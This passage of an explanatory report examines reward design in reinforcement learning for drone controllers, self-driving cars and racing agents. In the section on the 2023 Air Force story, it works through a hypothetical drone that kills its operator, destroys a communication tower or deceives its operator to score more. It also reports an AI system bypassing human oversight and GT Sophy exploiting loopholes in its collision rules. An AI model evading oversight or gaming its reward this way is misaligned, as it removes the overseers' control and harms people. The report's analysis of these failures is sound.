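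The progress term is even weaker. Without discounting, its total over a flight depends only on the first and last errors, like the potential-based shaping described earlier. With Koch's discount factor of 0.99, it is equivalent to a penalty of 0.01 points per step for each degree per second of error. Most of the incentive to follow the pilot's commands therefore comes from the low-output reward, which the drone receives only when it is close to the target.

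### Accurate flight with hot motors

Koch flew the best controller seven times. Its average error was 5 degrees per second, compared with 3 when Koch replayed the same commands in simulation. By this measure, the new model had almost eliminated the difference between simulation and flight.

The motors overheated, and the flight logs showed aggressive oscillations in the control signal. Koch was surprised by how much the oscillations differed from the simulation. (The printed average changes in motor output, 0.01 in flight and 0.08 in simulation, look swapped given the surrounding discussion.) In later tests by Mysore and colleagues, this controller drew an average of 22.87 amps, compared with 8.07 for a PID controller. Mysore's team had to limit the controller's flights to avoid damaging the drone.

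It was also the only controller that flew acceptably. Koch abandoned test flights of dozens of others because the drone visibly shook. Mysore and colleagues describe this as one controllable agent out of dozens. Koch does not say whether all the failed controllers were trained with the final reward, so that ratio may not be the success rate of that reward alone.

### RE+AL: fewer terms, multiplied together

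Mysore and colleagues, who belonged to the same research group, thought the reward was over-engineered. They found it so closely fitted to one network and one simulator that small changes to either could make training break down. Their replacement framework, RE+AL, uses three scores between 0 and 1:

- Tracking is 1 − error/300, so an error of 300 degrees per second or more scores 0.
- Power is 1 minus the distance of each motor's output from 0.34, averaged over the motors.
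- Smoothness is 1 minus the change in each motor's output, averaged in the same way.

The averages are geometric means, which multiply the four motors' scores and take the fourth root. The final reward combines the three scores similarly:

r = ∛(tracking × power × smoothness).

As in CaRL, the town-driving reward that also multiplies its terms, one very low score pulls down the whole reward. (The researchers add a tiny constant to each score so that a zero does not hide all differences in the others.)

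If a drone tracks its target perfectly but every motor jumps between 9 and 59 per cent power at each step, the old reward deducts 50 points. The network could recover those points by running the motors 5 percentage points lower on average. Under RE+AL, power scores 0.75 and smoothness 0.5, so the reward is ∛0.375, or about 0.72, compared with 1 for steady motors. A controller that kept the motors steady would have to miss its target by about 187 degrees per second to score that low.

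A designer who uses multiplication still has to exercise judgement, because the figure of 300 determines how much tracking error is as bad as a given change in motor power, much as a weight would.

RE+AL changed the network's inputs as well as the reward. The earlier network received only the tracking error and its latest change. Mysore and colleagues added the drone's rotation speed, because the same error can need a different correction at a different speed. They also added the network's previous output, because it is hard to learn to make small changes to an output without knowing what it was.

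RE+AL also changed the practice commands. In Koch's training, the drone had to stay still, jump to a random rotation speed, hold it for two seconds and return to rest. Pilots rarely fly like that, so RE+AL used smoothly varying random commands. It ended an attempt when the error grew too large, and it stopped training after about 1 million steps instead of 10 million. Longer training improved the results in simulation but tended to make them worse on the real drone.

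Every RE+AL controller the team trained was fit to fly. Tracking error in flight averaged 4.2 degrees per second, compared with 5.19 for the best Neuroflight controller. The strongest high-frequency oscillation was much smaller, and its frequency fell from about 330 to 130 Hz. Average current fell to 5.86 amps, with a large standard deviation of 3.10. Training took less than 50 minutes instead of nearly 9 hours.

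Some controllers still favoured yaw over the other two axes. A large yaw command could cause a sudden jerk in roll or pitch, which the pilot could quickly correct.

### CAPS: smoothness outside the reward

The same group also tried removing smoothness from the reward altogether. *Regularizing Action Policies for Smooth Control with Reinforcement Learning* (Mysore, Mabsout and colleagues, 2020) describes their method, Conditioning for Action Policy Smoothness (CAPS).

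A reward affects a policy indirectly. The learning algorithm has to estimate from experience how each action affects later rewards, and those estimates can be poor. But the smoothness of a policy depends only on its own outputs, which the algorithm can calculate directly. CAPS therefore subtracts two penalties from the quantity that training maximises:

J_CAPS = J − λ_T L_T − λ_S L_S.

J is the usual reward-based training objective, and the two λs set the strength of the penalties. L_T, the temporal penalty, is the distance between the policy's outputs in one state and in the next. If the outputs change from (0.30, 0.30, 0.30, 0.30) to (0.36, 0.30, 0.30, 0.22), the distance is √(0.06² + 0.08²) = 0.10.

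The spatial penalty, L_S, compares the policy's output in a state with its output after the algorithm adds a little random noise to that state. If sensor noise changes a gyroscope reading from 10 to 11 degrees per second, the motors should barely respond.

With these penalties in place, the reward needed only tracking error and a term for minimum thrust. The thrust term was added back because real flight needed a baseline output of roughly 30 per cent to compensate for gravity.

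The table combines results from the two papers. The roughness score weights each frequency in the motor signal by its strength, so large, fast oscillations score highest. Lower is better in every column.

| Controller | Flight error (degrees per second) | Flight current (amps) | Roughness in simulation | Roughness in flight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PID | 5.01 | 8.07 | 0.29 | 0.40 |
| Neuroflight | 5.19 | 22.87 | 3.23 | 4.30 |
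| RE+AL | 4.20 | 5.86 | Not reported | Not reported |
| Temporal penalty only | 7.82 | 7.59 | 0.056 | 1.10 |
| Spatial penalty only | 14.85 | 4.59 | 0.021 | 0.37 |
| CAPS, both penalties | 9.28 | 4.86 | 0.021 | 0.16 |

CAPS cut the current by 79 per cent compared with Neuroflight, and the reported power saving of almost 80 per cent is based on this reduction. All 10 controllers the team trained with CAPS were fit to fly. But the tracking error rose from 5.19 to 9.28 degrees per second, which Mysore and colleagues considered acceptable for real flight, though a racing pilot might not.

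Engineers usually smooth a noisy control signal by filtering it after it leaves the controller. The CAPS paper found this unreliable with neural networks. A filter delays and alters the effect of each command, and a network trained without one may overcompensate. In a simple simulated task, one type of filter caused a complete loss of control. Training with the filter in place worked on some simple tasks but not on the drone.

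### Was the reward or the simulator to blame?

The simulator had known faults. It treated the relation between motor speed and thrust as constant, although Koch's measurements showed that it varied. Koch also estimated the drone's mass distribution by assuming that each part had uniform density, and switched off gravity during training. A network could have learned to control the drone smoothly in simulation and then encountered delays and forces on the real drone that were absent from its training.

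RE+AL kept Koch's improved simulator, and its controllers flew without the excessive heat. This is good evidence that these faults were not enough on their own to overheat the motors. A more realistic simulator might not have helped. When Koch turned gravity on during training, the networks still learned to track their targets, but power use and oscillation became harder to reduce.

Mysore and colleagues also directly measured the gap between the simulator and real flight. They took 160 half-second segments of real flight, started the simulator in the same state as each segment and replayed the recorded motor signals. After 0.003 seconds, roughly two control steps, the simulated and real rotation speeds differed by an average of 3.05 degrees per second. The difference grew much larger over longer periods. The researchers argue that the gap should not cause a catastrophic failure, because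 a controller that makes a new decision every 0.0014 seconds needs the simulator to be accurate only over the shorter period.

This argument is weaker than it looks because a controller responds to the results of its own earlier actions, so a small error at each step can build into an oscillation. In a second test, the researchers gave controllers the same pilot commands in simulation and in flight, and the rotation speeds differed by an average of 6.48 degrees per second. That was within the range they expected, but they calculated the range from RE+AL's tracking error. The test therefore shows that RE+AL could cope with the difference between simulation and flight, but not whether a rougher controller could.

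By the measure used in the CAPS comparison, most of the roughness in Neuroflight's control signal was already present in simulation. The simulated signal was 11 times as rough as the PID controller's, although Mysore and colleagues describe Neuroflight's control as smooth in simulation. The signal was only a third rougher on the real drone.

A policy can still be smooth in simulation but too sensitive for a real drone. The controller trained with only the temporal penalty had very low roughness in simulation but about 20 times more in flight. Adding the spatial penalty, which trains the network to ignore small differences in its inputs, cut roughness in flight from 1.10 to 0.16.

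Neither redesign shows that the five-part reward caused the overheating, because both changed other things too. RE+AL changed the reward, inputs, practice commands and stopping point together, and CAPS simplified the reward while adding its penalties. Neither was compared with a version that kept Neuroflight's reward and made only the other changes. Mysore and colleagues separately tested multiplying the parts of a reward together on four standard simulated tasks, none of them involving a drone. With the multiplied reward, results varied less between training runs in 19 of 24 comparisons, but one learning algorithm failed to learn one of the tasks.

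Calling a reward "over-engineered" also does not mean it is misspecified in the sense used earlier. A Neuroflight flight with oscillating motors would earn less than one with the same tracking and average power but steady motors, because it would lose more points for changes in output. The reward therefore ranks these two flights correctly by the check that Knox and colleagues suggest, which points to a problem in learning.

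A toy experiment in the CAPS paper supports this. The task was to move a point to a target, with no noise or complicated physics, and the best action was to move by the remaining distance. The trained policies instead tended to overshoot and oscillate around the target. The researchers suspect that policies form this habit early in training and then fail to unlearn it. The drone's motors most likely overheated because the five-part reward made smooth control hard to learn, and the simulator's faults then made a rough controller somewhat rougher.

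### Where engineering knowledge helped

The people who designed the original reward knew drones well. Koch came to the research through drone racing, and an experienced racing pilot flew the first tests. If they hadn't known how motors burn out, they might have looked only at tracking error and considered the controller a success.

That knowledge was less useful when it became a list of prohibited behaviours with enormous penalties. A controller should never command more than full power, but a billion-point penalty for doing so outweighs everything else the network is supposed to learn.

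Much of the useful knowledge went into parts of the training other than the reward. Measuring the motors and modelling the right drone helped reduce the average flight error from 15 to 5 degrees per second, though Koch also changed the reward and enlarged the network. The team used its knowledge of how pilots use their sticks to improve the practice commands, and its understanding of feedback to improve the inputs. Even RE+AL's most specific reward value, 34 per cent power, was a measurement of the average thrust the drone needed to hover under a tuned PID controller.

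### Quadrotor rewards in 2025 and 2026

Recent controllers still use hand-weighted sums as rewards. Yu and Lee (2025), in *Equivariant Reinforcement Learning Frameworks for Quadrotor Low-Level Control*, penalise errors in position, heading, velocity and rotation speed, and add a large penalty for crashing. They also penalise accumulated error, an idea taken from PID control. A drone that hovers 5 centimetres too low has only a small error at each moment, but the accumulated error grows until correcting the height becomes worthwhile. They let old errors fade from the total so that sensor noise and delays cannot make it grow without limit.

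Yu and Lee built other knowledge into the network itself. Rotating a quadrotor and its target together about a vertical axis should not change which motor commands are best. They designed the network around this symmetry so that it does not have to learn the same manoeuvre separately for every compass direction. They trained it with randomly varied physics and then used it to fly a real drone.

Lagos Suarez, Saradagi and colleagues (2026), in *A Heuristic Approach for Performance Tuning in RL-based Quadrotor Control*, give rules for adjusting a reward to produce faster or gentler flight. Their reward for horizontal position has a wide part and a narrow part. In the baseline version, it is proportional to

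0.6e^(−0.5d²) + 0.4e^(−20d²),

where d is the distance from the target in metres. At 1 metre, almost all of the reward comes from the wide part, which guides the drone towards the target. Between 10 centimetres and the target, the wide part rises by only 0.003 but the narrow part rises by 0.073, so the drone still has a reason to correct the last few centimetres.

The researchers also adjusted the termination conditions, which are limits that end a training attempt if the drone tilts too far or moves too fast. Because the drone collects no more reward once an attempt ends, these limits act as penalties even though they aren't part of the reward formula. For gentle inspection flights, they cut the maximum speed from 0.8 to 0.2 metres per second and tightened the limit on rotation.

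For gentle flight, Lagos Suarez and colleagues reduced the weight of the smoothness penalty from 0.1 to 0.02, because a strong penalty combined with tight rotation limits can leave the drone hovering well away from its target. Across 100 simulated trials of each policy, the final errors stayed within 2 per cent. The researchers have not yet tested the policies on hardware, where Neuroflight's problems appeared.

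*E2E-Fly* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews quadrotor research and concludes that "no systematic guideline for reward design exists" and that designers rely on trial-and-error tuning and expert knowledge. It offers a set of common ingredients: a reward for progress and penalties for abrupt actions, excessive tilt or speed, and collisions.

Sun and colleagues treat work on the simulator as a separate task. They measure the real drone's properties, model its delays and sensor noise, and vary the simulated physics during training. Before a full flight test, they run the policy in a second simulator and then on a real drone, which avoids simulated obstacles while flying in an empty space. A hardware test like this could reveal overheating motors before the drone flies near real obstacles.

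## Accidents, recalls and the 2023 story of a drone that attacked its operator

Apart from the racing drone's hot motors, the failures described so far happened in simulators and video games. The story that spread in 2023, about a military drone whose reward led it to kill its operator, described a test that never took place, even in simulation. Real accidents and recalls are better evidence. The two that investigators and regulators documented most fully involve trade-offs that engineers set by hand.

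### The drone that lost points for killing its operator

In May 2023, Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, spoke at a Royal Aeronautical Society summit in London. The War Zone's *Air Force Colonel Now Says Drone That Turned On Its Operator* quotes the Society's report of his talk. Hamilton described a simulated drone sent to find and destroy surface-to-air missile sites, with a human operator making the final decision on each strike. In his account, the drone earned points for destroying sites, but the operator sometimes refused permission, so it killed the operator. When the trainers deducted points for killing the operator, the drone instead destroyed the communication tower the operator used to contact it.

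On 2 June, the Society added a notice that Hamilton had admitted he "mis-spoke". He said the simulation was a thought experiment from outside the military. He added that the Air Force had never run it and did not need to run it to see that it was a "plausible outcome". An Air Force spokesperson, Ann Stefanek, also denied that the simulation had taken place. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact had no further details about where the thought experiment came from, according to *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone 'attacked' operators* (2023).

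Neither outlet could confirm the denial independently. Full Fact could not verify exactly which simulations the Air Force and its partners had run, and The War Zone noted that headquarters press officers might not know about an obscure test at Hamilton's base in Florida. But Hamilton was the only source for the story, and he had withdrawn it.

The story is still a reasonable illustration of how a patched reward can fail. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each site is worth 10 points and the operator approves strikes on six sites out of ten. An obedient drone earns 60 points, while one that kills the operator and destroys all ten sites earns 100. A 200-point penalty for killing the operator makes that worse than obeying, but destroying the tower carries no penalty and still lets the drone earn 100. If the designers penalise that too, the drone can still earn 40 points more than an obedient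 one by flying out of radio range and destroying every site.

A better fix would award points only for destroying sites that the operator has approved. The drone would then gain nothing by silencing the operator, although it might still earn more points by misleading the operator into approving more strikes.

The story is very weak evidence. Calculating what a formula rewards doesn't show whether a learner will find that behavior. Randløv and Alstrøm's learner actually rode in circles. For Hamilton's drone to do what he described, someone would have had to build a simulator in which missiles could destroy the operator and the tower, and let the drone fire without permission. If firing had required permission, a drone that killed its operator could not have scored again. The policy would also have had to hit the operator by chance during training and score more afterwards. The War Zone asked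 why the designers would deduct points for such an attack when they could have made it impossible.

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 better-sourced accounts of surprising AI behaviour, partly because such stories usually circulate as informal cautionary tales. The scientists involved supplied 16 of the accounts, and the rest come from interviews and publications. An earlier collection by Lehman and colleagues (2020) covered evolutionary algorithms, which repeatedly vary and select candidate solutions. *AI Finds A Way* extends it to reinforcement learning and other methods, and mostly excludes tests staged to see whether a system will manipulate people. In one case, a system bypassed human oversight of a physical manipulation task. The collection is good evidence that such behaviour occurs, but it cannot show how often, because it leaves out training runs in which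 nothing surprising happened.

### The Uber test car that did not brake

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

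| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Radar detected the woman, and the software classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.5 | About 45 | The classification switched between "other", vehicle and bicycle |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | The software planned a path around an unknown object |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | The software recognised an emergency and held off braking |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | The software sounded an alert and planned to slow down gradually |
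| 0.02 | 39.0 | The human operator took the steering wheel |

Each time the classification changed, the software discarded the object's earlier positions, so it never detected that she was crossing the road. Its designers had not allowed for people crossing outside marked crossings. Uber's operators told investigators that they occasionally encountered such pedestrians, and their training had prepared them for it.

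In the last 1.2 seconds, the car followed rules that Uber had set. The software treated a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s², or changing the braking by more than 5 m/s² per second. It then held off braking for one second, without alerting the operator, while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. Uber told investigators that it had added this delay because false alarms could make the car brake or swerve violently. If the car could still avoid the collision within both limits after the delay, it braked as hard as the limits allowed. Otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed gradually, rather than braking hard to make the crash less severe.

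A rough calculation from the recorded speeds shows that the car covered about 22 metres in the last 1.2 seconds before impact. Braking at 7 m/s² from the start of that period would have cut its speed at impact from 39 mph to roughly 17 mph. But under Uber's other limit, the braking would have taken 1.4 seconds to build up to 7 m/s², so even without the delay the car would have been doing more than 30 mph at impact. Police estimated that the car could brake at about 9 m/s² on that road. At that rate it would have needed about 21 metres to stop, so immediate full braking might just have avoided the collision.

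The car also had Volvo's emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. The companies considered the two systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritise between conflicting commands. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement, assuming that the sensors worked perfectly. Its system avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

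A misspecified reward could teach a car the same rule about unavoidable crashes. Suppose a reward deducts 100 points for any collision and 5 for hard braking. Braking hard is worthwhile if it prevents a collision, but if the collision is unavoidable, it raises the loss from 100 to 105, so the best policy is to brake gently. Now suppose the collision penalty is 2 points for each mph at impact. The car loses 78 points if it hits someone at 39 mph, but only 39 (34 + 5) if it brakes hard and hits them at 17 mph. Abouelazm and colleagues found uniform collision penalties in many published rewards. With such a penalty, a car that also loses points for harsh braking has no reason to soften a crash it cannot prevent.

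The difference is that Uber's engineers chose this behaviour directly, rather than a learning algorithm discovering it by maximising a score, and the software followed its rules as written. The engineers' mistake was closer to a bad assumption about the rest of the system, because they relied on the operator to handle emergencies. While the car was moving, she had spent about a third of the time looking down towards the centre console, where she had put her phone.

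The NTSB found that the operator's distraction was the probable cause and that Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision contributed. It concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. It accepted that a short delay before braking might be technically reasonable in a system prone to false alarms, but found that not braking hard when a crash was unavoidable made testing on public roads more dangerous. Uber later changed the software to brake as hard as its limits allowed in that situation and to keep the record of an object's movements after reclassifying it. It also enabled Volvo's emergency braking while its own software was driving.

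### Tesla's rolling stops

In October 2020, Tesla gave some drivers a test version of its Full Self-Driving software, which required constant supervision despite its name. The software could let cars roll through certain junctions without stopping. Tesla described the feature in a recall filing to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle-safety regulator.

*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022) lists seven conditions for the car to pass through a junction without a complete stop. The driver had to have enabled the feature, the junction had to have stop signs on every approach, and every road into it had to have a speed limit of 30 mph or less. The car had to be travelling below 5.6 mph (9 km/h) and have a clear enough view. There had to be no relevant moving cars nearby, and no relevant pedestrians or cyclists. If any condition was not met, the car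 stopped completely.

Tesla met the regulator twice in January 2022 and then recalled all 53,822 affected cars, using a software update to disable the feature. The company knew of no collisions or injuries connected with the feature. Claims Journal (2022) reported that Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, insisted there were "no safety issues". CBS News' *Tesla Recall* quotes the regulator as saying that a defect can include "intentional design choices that are unsafe".

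A reward could encourage rolling stops if it penalized only the offences for which a car was fined. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a complete stop loses 0.3 points for the time it takes, a fine deducts 200 points, and police catch one rolling stop in 10,000. A rolling stop would then lose an average of 0.02 points, compared with 0.3 for a complete stop. Deducting 200 points for every offence, whether or not police noticed it, would make stopping the better choice.

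In the Tesla case, the company had written the behaviour down as a list of conditions, so anyone who read the list could predict what the car would do, and Tesla could remove the feature by switching it off. If a policy had instead learned from its reward to roll through junctions, Tesla would have had to change the reward, retrain the policy, and check that it now stopped and had not developed another fault.

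Tesla and the regulator also disagreed about the true objective. The feature worked as Tesla intended and was a defect only by the regulator's standard. Whether it counts as misspecification under the earlier definition depends on who judges which policy is better.

### Where rewards enter newer driving systems

The 2026 survey *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* describes reinforcement learning as a way to refine a policy that can already drive. The policy usually learns first from recorded data, often by imitating human driving. Reinforcement learning then samples possible drives and scores them, an approach inspired by chatbot training.

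The scores can come from hand-written measures of collisions and lane-keeping, or from a learned critic, a network trained to judge driving. Other methods use a learned model of how traffic will develop, compare a drive with what would have happened after a different action, or check whether the car's actions match its stated reasoning. A learned critic has no short formula to read, but an auditor with access to it could still run the comparison that Knox and colleagues used, by using it to score a crash and a parked car.

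In the simulated motorway merge, policies that began by driving like humans still learned to block the ramp, so starting with a competent driver did not make the reward harmless.

The survey does not establish which of these methods companies use in cars on public roads. Companies' recall filings with NHTSA do not help much either, because they describe what a vehicle did wrong and how the company fixed it, but usually not how the software learned to drive.

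### Recalls that may involve a faulty trade-off

The recall that most resembles a case of reward misspecification followed a minor crash. On 21 May 2024, an empty Waymo robotaxi hit a wooden utility pole at 8 mph while pulling over in a Phoenix alley, according to The Robot Report. According to Waymo's filing, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), such a collision could happen if the perception system gave a pole "a low damage score". The filing does not define this score, which presumably estimates how much harm hitting the object would do. A car needs such an estimate because driving over a plastic bag is safer than swerving into traffic to avoid it.

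If the software weighed this score against other factors, it may have given too little weight to avoiding the pole, as a policy would if its reward had too small a collision penalty. But the error could have been in the score rather than in the formula that used it. The map also mattered, because it showed no hard road edge between the pole and the road surface. Waymo updated the software and the map for 672 vehicles. The filing lists the cause of the defect as "NR", for "not reported".

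*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes a larger Waymo recall, covering 3,871 vehicles that could enter motorway construction zones and drive through them at speed. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. Waymo attributed this to "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards", failing to recognise the construction zone, or both. The update improved recognition, changed the priorities and made cars slow down when they detected a possible construction zone. It is unclear from the defect description whether engineers had set the old priorities by hand or the software had learned them.

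Other cases are even less clear. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened preliminary evaluation PE26003 into Avride's automated driving system* summarises an investigation into 16 crashes of Avride robotaxis, all with a safety monitor in the driver's seat. One crash caused a minor injury. The regulator said the cars' driving might indicate "inappropriate assertiveness" and insufficient competence. In August 2026, Avride recalled 223 vehicles because they might change lanes or merge without yielding. Avride said incidents per mile had fallen steadily. A reward that overvalued progress could produce assertive driving, but so could poor predictions of what other drivers will do.

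NHTSA has also been investigating Tesla since 2025 over 58 incidents in which cars using the company's self-driving technology reportedly broke traffic laws, leading to more than a dozen crashes and fires and nearly two dozen injuries (Condon, 2026, *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash*). A car might break a traffic law because its training gave too little weight to obeying it, or because the car misread a sign.

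None of these documents traces an accident to a reward function.

### Why a faulty reward is hard to see from outside

A self-driving car does not need its reward function after training, so its recorder can store what the sensors detected and what the policy did without storing the reward. The NTSB could identify Uber's braking rules because they were part of the software running in the car, and Uber supplied detailed data and a playback of what its sensors had detected. To examine a learned policy in the same way, investigators would need the reward, the discount factor and the training conditions, possibly from several rounds of training. They could then apply the check that Knox and colleagues suggest, which compares the return of the recorded crash with the return of a similar drive without a crash.

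A single crash may not reveal a bad trade-off. If a car takes tight gaps in traffic to save time, an occasional crash looks like a misjudgement of distance. To notice that the car kept taking such gaps, investigators would need records of all the trips on which nothing went wrong.

Another Waymo recall concerned cars that drove past stopped school buses. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* limits the defect to software released on or after 20 August 2025 and before the 5 November release. This suggests that an update introduced the problem, but the update could have changed the training, the perception system or a hand-written rule.

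After a crash, it is sometimes unclear at first whether the software was driving. In June 2026, a Tesla left a residential street in Katy, Texas, at high speed and killed a woman in her home. The driver told police that the self-driving software was on. According to Condon, the NTSB found that he had overridden the software by pressing the accelerator all the way down.

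## Expert-written rewards in drone racing and car racing

Accident reports seldom mention reward functions, but two racing projects, one with drones and one with cars, have published theirs in full. Specialists wrote both rewards by hand, and the policies trained with them beat human champions. These projects are the best evidence that hand-written rewards can work, although the specialists contributed much more than the reward formulas.

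### Swift's four reward terms

Drone-racing pilots steer quadrotors through a course of gates while watching video from a camera on board. Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2023), in *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning*, describe Swift, a drone that races using only its own camera, motion sensors and computer. Its reward at each step is

r = r_progress + r_camera + r_command − r_crash.

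The progress term is λ₁(dₜ₋₁ − dₜ), where d is the distance to the centre of the next gate and λ₁ is a weight. Flying a metre away from the gate loses as much reward as flying a metre closer earns, so Swift could not gain reward by circling the way the simulated bicycle did. Every lap earns about the same progress reward whatever the route, but each training attempt lasted 1,500 steps, so a faster drone passed more gates and earned more.

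The camera term is λ₂ exp(λ₃δ⁴), where δ is the angle between the camera's direction and the centre of the next gate, and λ₃ is negative. Because δ is raised to the fourth power, small angles barely reduce the reward, while large ones reduce it sharply. If λ₃ were set to halve the reward at 30 degrees, for example, the drone would earn 96 per cent of the maximum at 15 degrees and almost nothing at 60.

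This term encodes knowledge about navigation. Swift uses its camera's view of the gates to correct its position estimate, so it can lose track of where it is if the camera points away from them for long. In the paper's simulated tests, position errors did not depend on where the camera pointed. In a simulator like that, a policy won't learn to face the gates unless the reward encourages it. The term still left room to improve on human habit. Human pilots turned to face the next gate earlier than Swift did, and Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that Swift had learned to rely on other cues during some manoeuvres.

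The command term penalizes fast rotation and abrupt changes between commands. Swift's policy chooses a total thrust and three rotation speeds, which an ordinary PID controller converts into motor signals. Unlike the policy that overheated the motors, Swift's does not control them directly.

A crash subtracts 5 points and ends the attempt. Suppose each metre of progress adds 1 point (an invented weight). A drone that flies 40 metres and then hits a gate scores about 35, while one that never takes off scores 0. This ranking is correct for Swift's races, because under their rules, if both drones crashed and could not continue, the one that had got further won. The same ranking would be a serious fault in a reward for a car on a public road.

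### Fifteen wins in 25 races

Swift raced three champions in June 2022 on a track in a hangar near Zurich, according to the University of Zurich's *Drone race*. Each race was three laps of a 75-metre course with seven gates, and the pilots had a week to practise. Swift won five of nine races against Alex Vanover, four of seven against Thomas Bitmatta and six of nine against Marvin Schaepper. Its fastest race was half a second quicker than the fastest by a human pilot.

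Swift lost four races by hitting its opponent, four by hitting a gate and two by being slower. Its policy had no information about the opponent, and its reward had no term for winning. A human pilot with a clear lead can slow down to avoid a crash, but Swift always tried to fly the fastest expected time. Kaufmann and colleagues note that it may therefore have risked too much when ahead and too little when behind.

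Swift needed a realistic simulator as well as its reward. Kaufmann and colleagues tested a policy from the earlier research behind Swift's progress term. It completed the course in a simulator with ideal physics and perfect knowledge of the drone's position, but could not finish a lap when they made either the physics or the position data realistic. For Swift, they recorded about 50 seconds of real flight, used the recordings to add realistic errors to the simulator, and trained its policy further.

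### Drone racing in 2025 and 2026

Swift's developers had collected flight data on the course where it raced. At the 2025 Abu Dhabi Autonomous Racing League (A2RL) championship, the organisers supplied the drones and designed the course. A team from Delft University of Technology won. The European Space Agency (ESA, 2025) described the win as the first time an autonomous drone had beaten human champions in an international competition. DeGeurin (2026) reports that the team's drone beat three former world champions.

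According to 张 (2026), in *荷兰一款AI控制无人机时速达百公里*, a Dutch AI-controlled drone reached 100 km/h using a single forward-facing camera and motion sensors. A small neural network, trained by reinforcement learning, sent commands directly to the drone's motors 500 times a second.

Human pilots can still beat autonomous drones. *Human edges AI in dramatic drone racing finale in Abu Dhabi* (Dajani, 2026) reports that TII Racing set the event's fastest autonomous lap, but its drone lost the best-of-nine final in January 2026 to the South Korean pilot Minchan Kim.

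Racing rewards have changed little since Swift. Sun and colleagues describe the usual reward as a heavily weighted progress term, a large crash penalty and a one-time bonus for success.

### Rewarding a fast lap in Gran Turismo

Car racing adds opponents who get in the way. In *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning* (2022), Wurman, Barrett and colleagues at Sony AI, Sony's research division, trained an agent called GT Sophy to race in Gran Turismo Sport. The game is a realistic PlayStation racing game made by Polyphony Digital.

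The most literal way to reward a short lap time is to deduct a fixed amount for every moment the lap takes. An early draft of the paper, quoted in the journal's *Peer Review File*, reported that a policy trained this way never learned to complete the track. GT Sophy instead earned a point, before weighting, for each metre it advanced along the centre line. Its position was measured as the nearest point on that line, so the car could take any racing line without losing reward for being off-centre.

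The full reward was a weighted sum, which the researchers tuned by hand.

| Term | Points before weighting | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Progress | Metres gained along the track, or 0 while off course | Speed |
| Off course | −time off course × speed² | Discourage cutting corners |
| Wall contact | −time in contact × speed² | Avoid walls |
| Tyre slip | A deduction that grows as the tyres slide sideways | Keep control |
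| Passing | Metres gained on nearby opponents, minus metres lost | Overtake and defend |
| Any collision | −1 while touching another car | Avoid contact |
| Rear-end collision | −(difference in velocity)² when hitting a car ahead | Avoid dangerous contact |
| Unsporting collision | −1, on one track only | Discourage clear-cut fouls |

The off-course penalty increases with speed because cutting a corner fast can gain a lot of ground. The penalty for each moment off course is four times as large at 200 km/h as at 100 km/h.

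With this kind of reward, GT Sophy learned to get round the track within hours, and within a day or two it was faster than 95 per cent of the human players in a reference dataset. It then trained for at least nine more days to cut the last tenths of a second from its lap times. In time trials in July 2021, it beat three top drivers, each on a different track, by 0.2 to 1.8 seconds.

Even this simple objective depended on the game's definition of off course, which required at least three tyres to be out of bounds. GT Sophy sometimes put two on the grass. Peter Wurman, who led the project, told Digital Trends that this was legal in the game but not quite possible in a real race car. His team later changed the training to keep the car between the lines.

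GT Sophy did not learn to overtake from the progress reward alone, because it could collect plenty of reward by following a fast opponent without risking a collision. The passing term corrected this by adding reward for each metre gained on a nearby car. It also deducted a point for each metre lost, so the policy could not gain reward by repeatedly letting a rival past and overtaking again.

### Deciding who caused a collision

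The game already measures lap time, but sportsmanship depends on human judgement. Racing rules tolerate some accidental contact, and officials called stewards consider the circumstances before deciding who deserves a penalty. GT Sophy received data from the game showing that it had touched another car, but not who was to blame. On the Gran Turismo website, Wurman said the team had "underestimated how hard it would be to get the sportsmanship side of it right".

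Sony AI's *Don't Cross That Line! How Our AI Agent Learned Sportsmanship* (2022) describes several failed attempts. The researchers began by penalising every collision, which sometimes made GT Sophy brake too much around other cars or give way to them. To show the effect more clearly, they trained a version with very large penalties. It pulled over, waited for everyone to pass and then drove round alone.

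They then tried to penalise only the collisions that GT Sophy caused. They did not have enough labelled examples to train a network to assign blame, so they wrote rules based on the examples they had and on conversations with stewards. GT Sophy found loopholes in every version. A rule that always blames the car behind, for instance, would let a driver brake sharply in front of a rival and receive no penalty for the crash.

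About a week before the first match, GT Sophy raced some of Polyphony Digital's best drivers. It pushed opponents out of the way and blocked them so aggressively that the researchers were told it would be disqualified from the real event.

The solution was to combine the two approaches. A small penalty for any contact closed the loopholes, and larger penalties covered the worst cases without making GT Sophy avoid all contact. For example, the penalty for hitting a car ahead was four times as large at a speed difference of 20 km/h as at 10 km/h. Circuit de la Sarthe, the track modelled on Le Mans, also needed the unsporting-collision penalty. This penalty applied to rear-ending or sideswiping a car on a straight, and to any collision in a bend unless an opponent had hit GT Sophy from behind.

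The penalty for any contact had made GT Sophy timid in the early tests, but it no longer did. Sony AI attributes the difference to better driving skills and better training opponents. Training against copies of itself does not prepare GT Sophy for human drivers, who may brake slightly earlier than expected. Policies trained only against the game's built-in drivers caused many collisions, while those trained against aggressive opponents learned to stay away from other cars and became uncompetitive. The right size for a collision penalty therefore depends on the training opponents.

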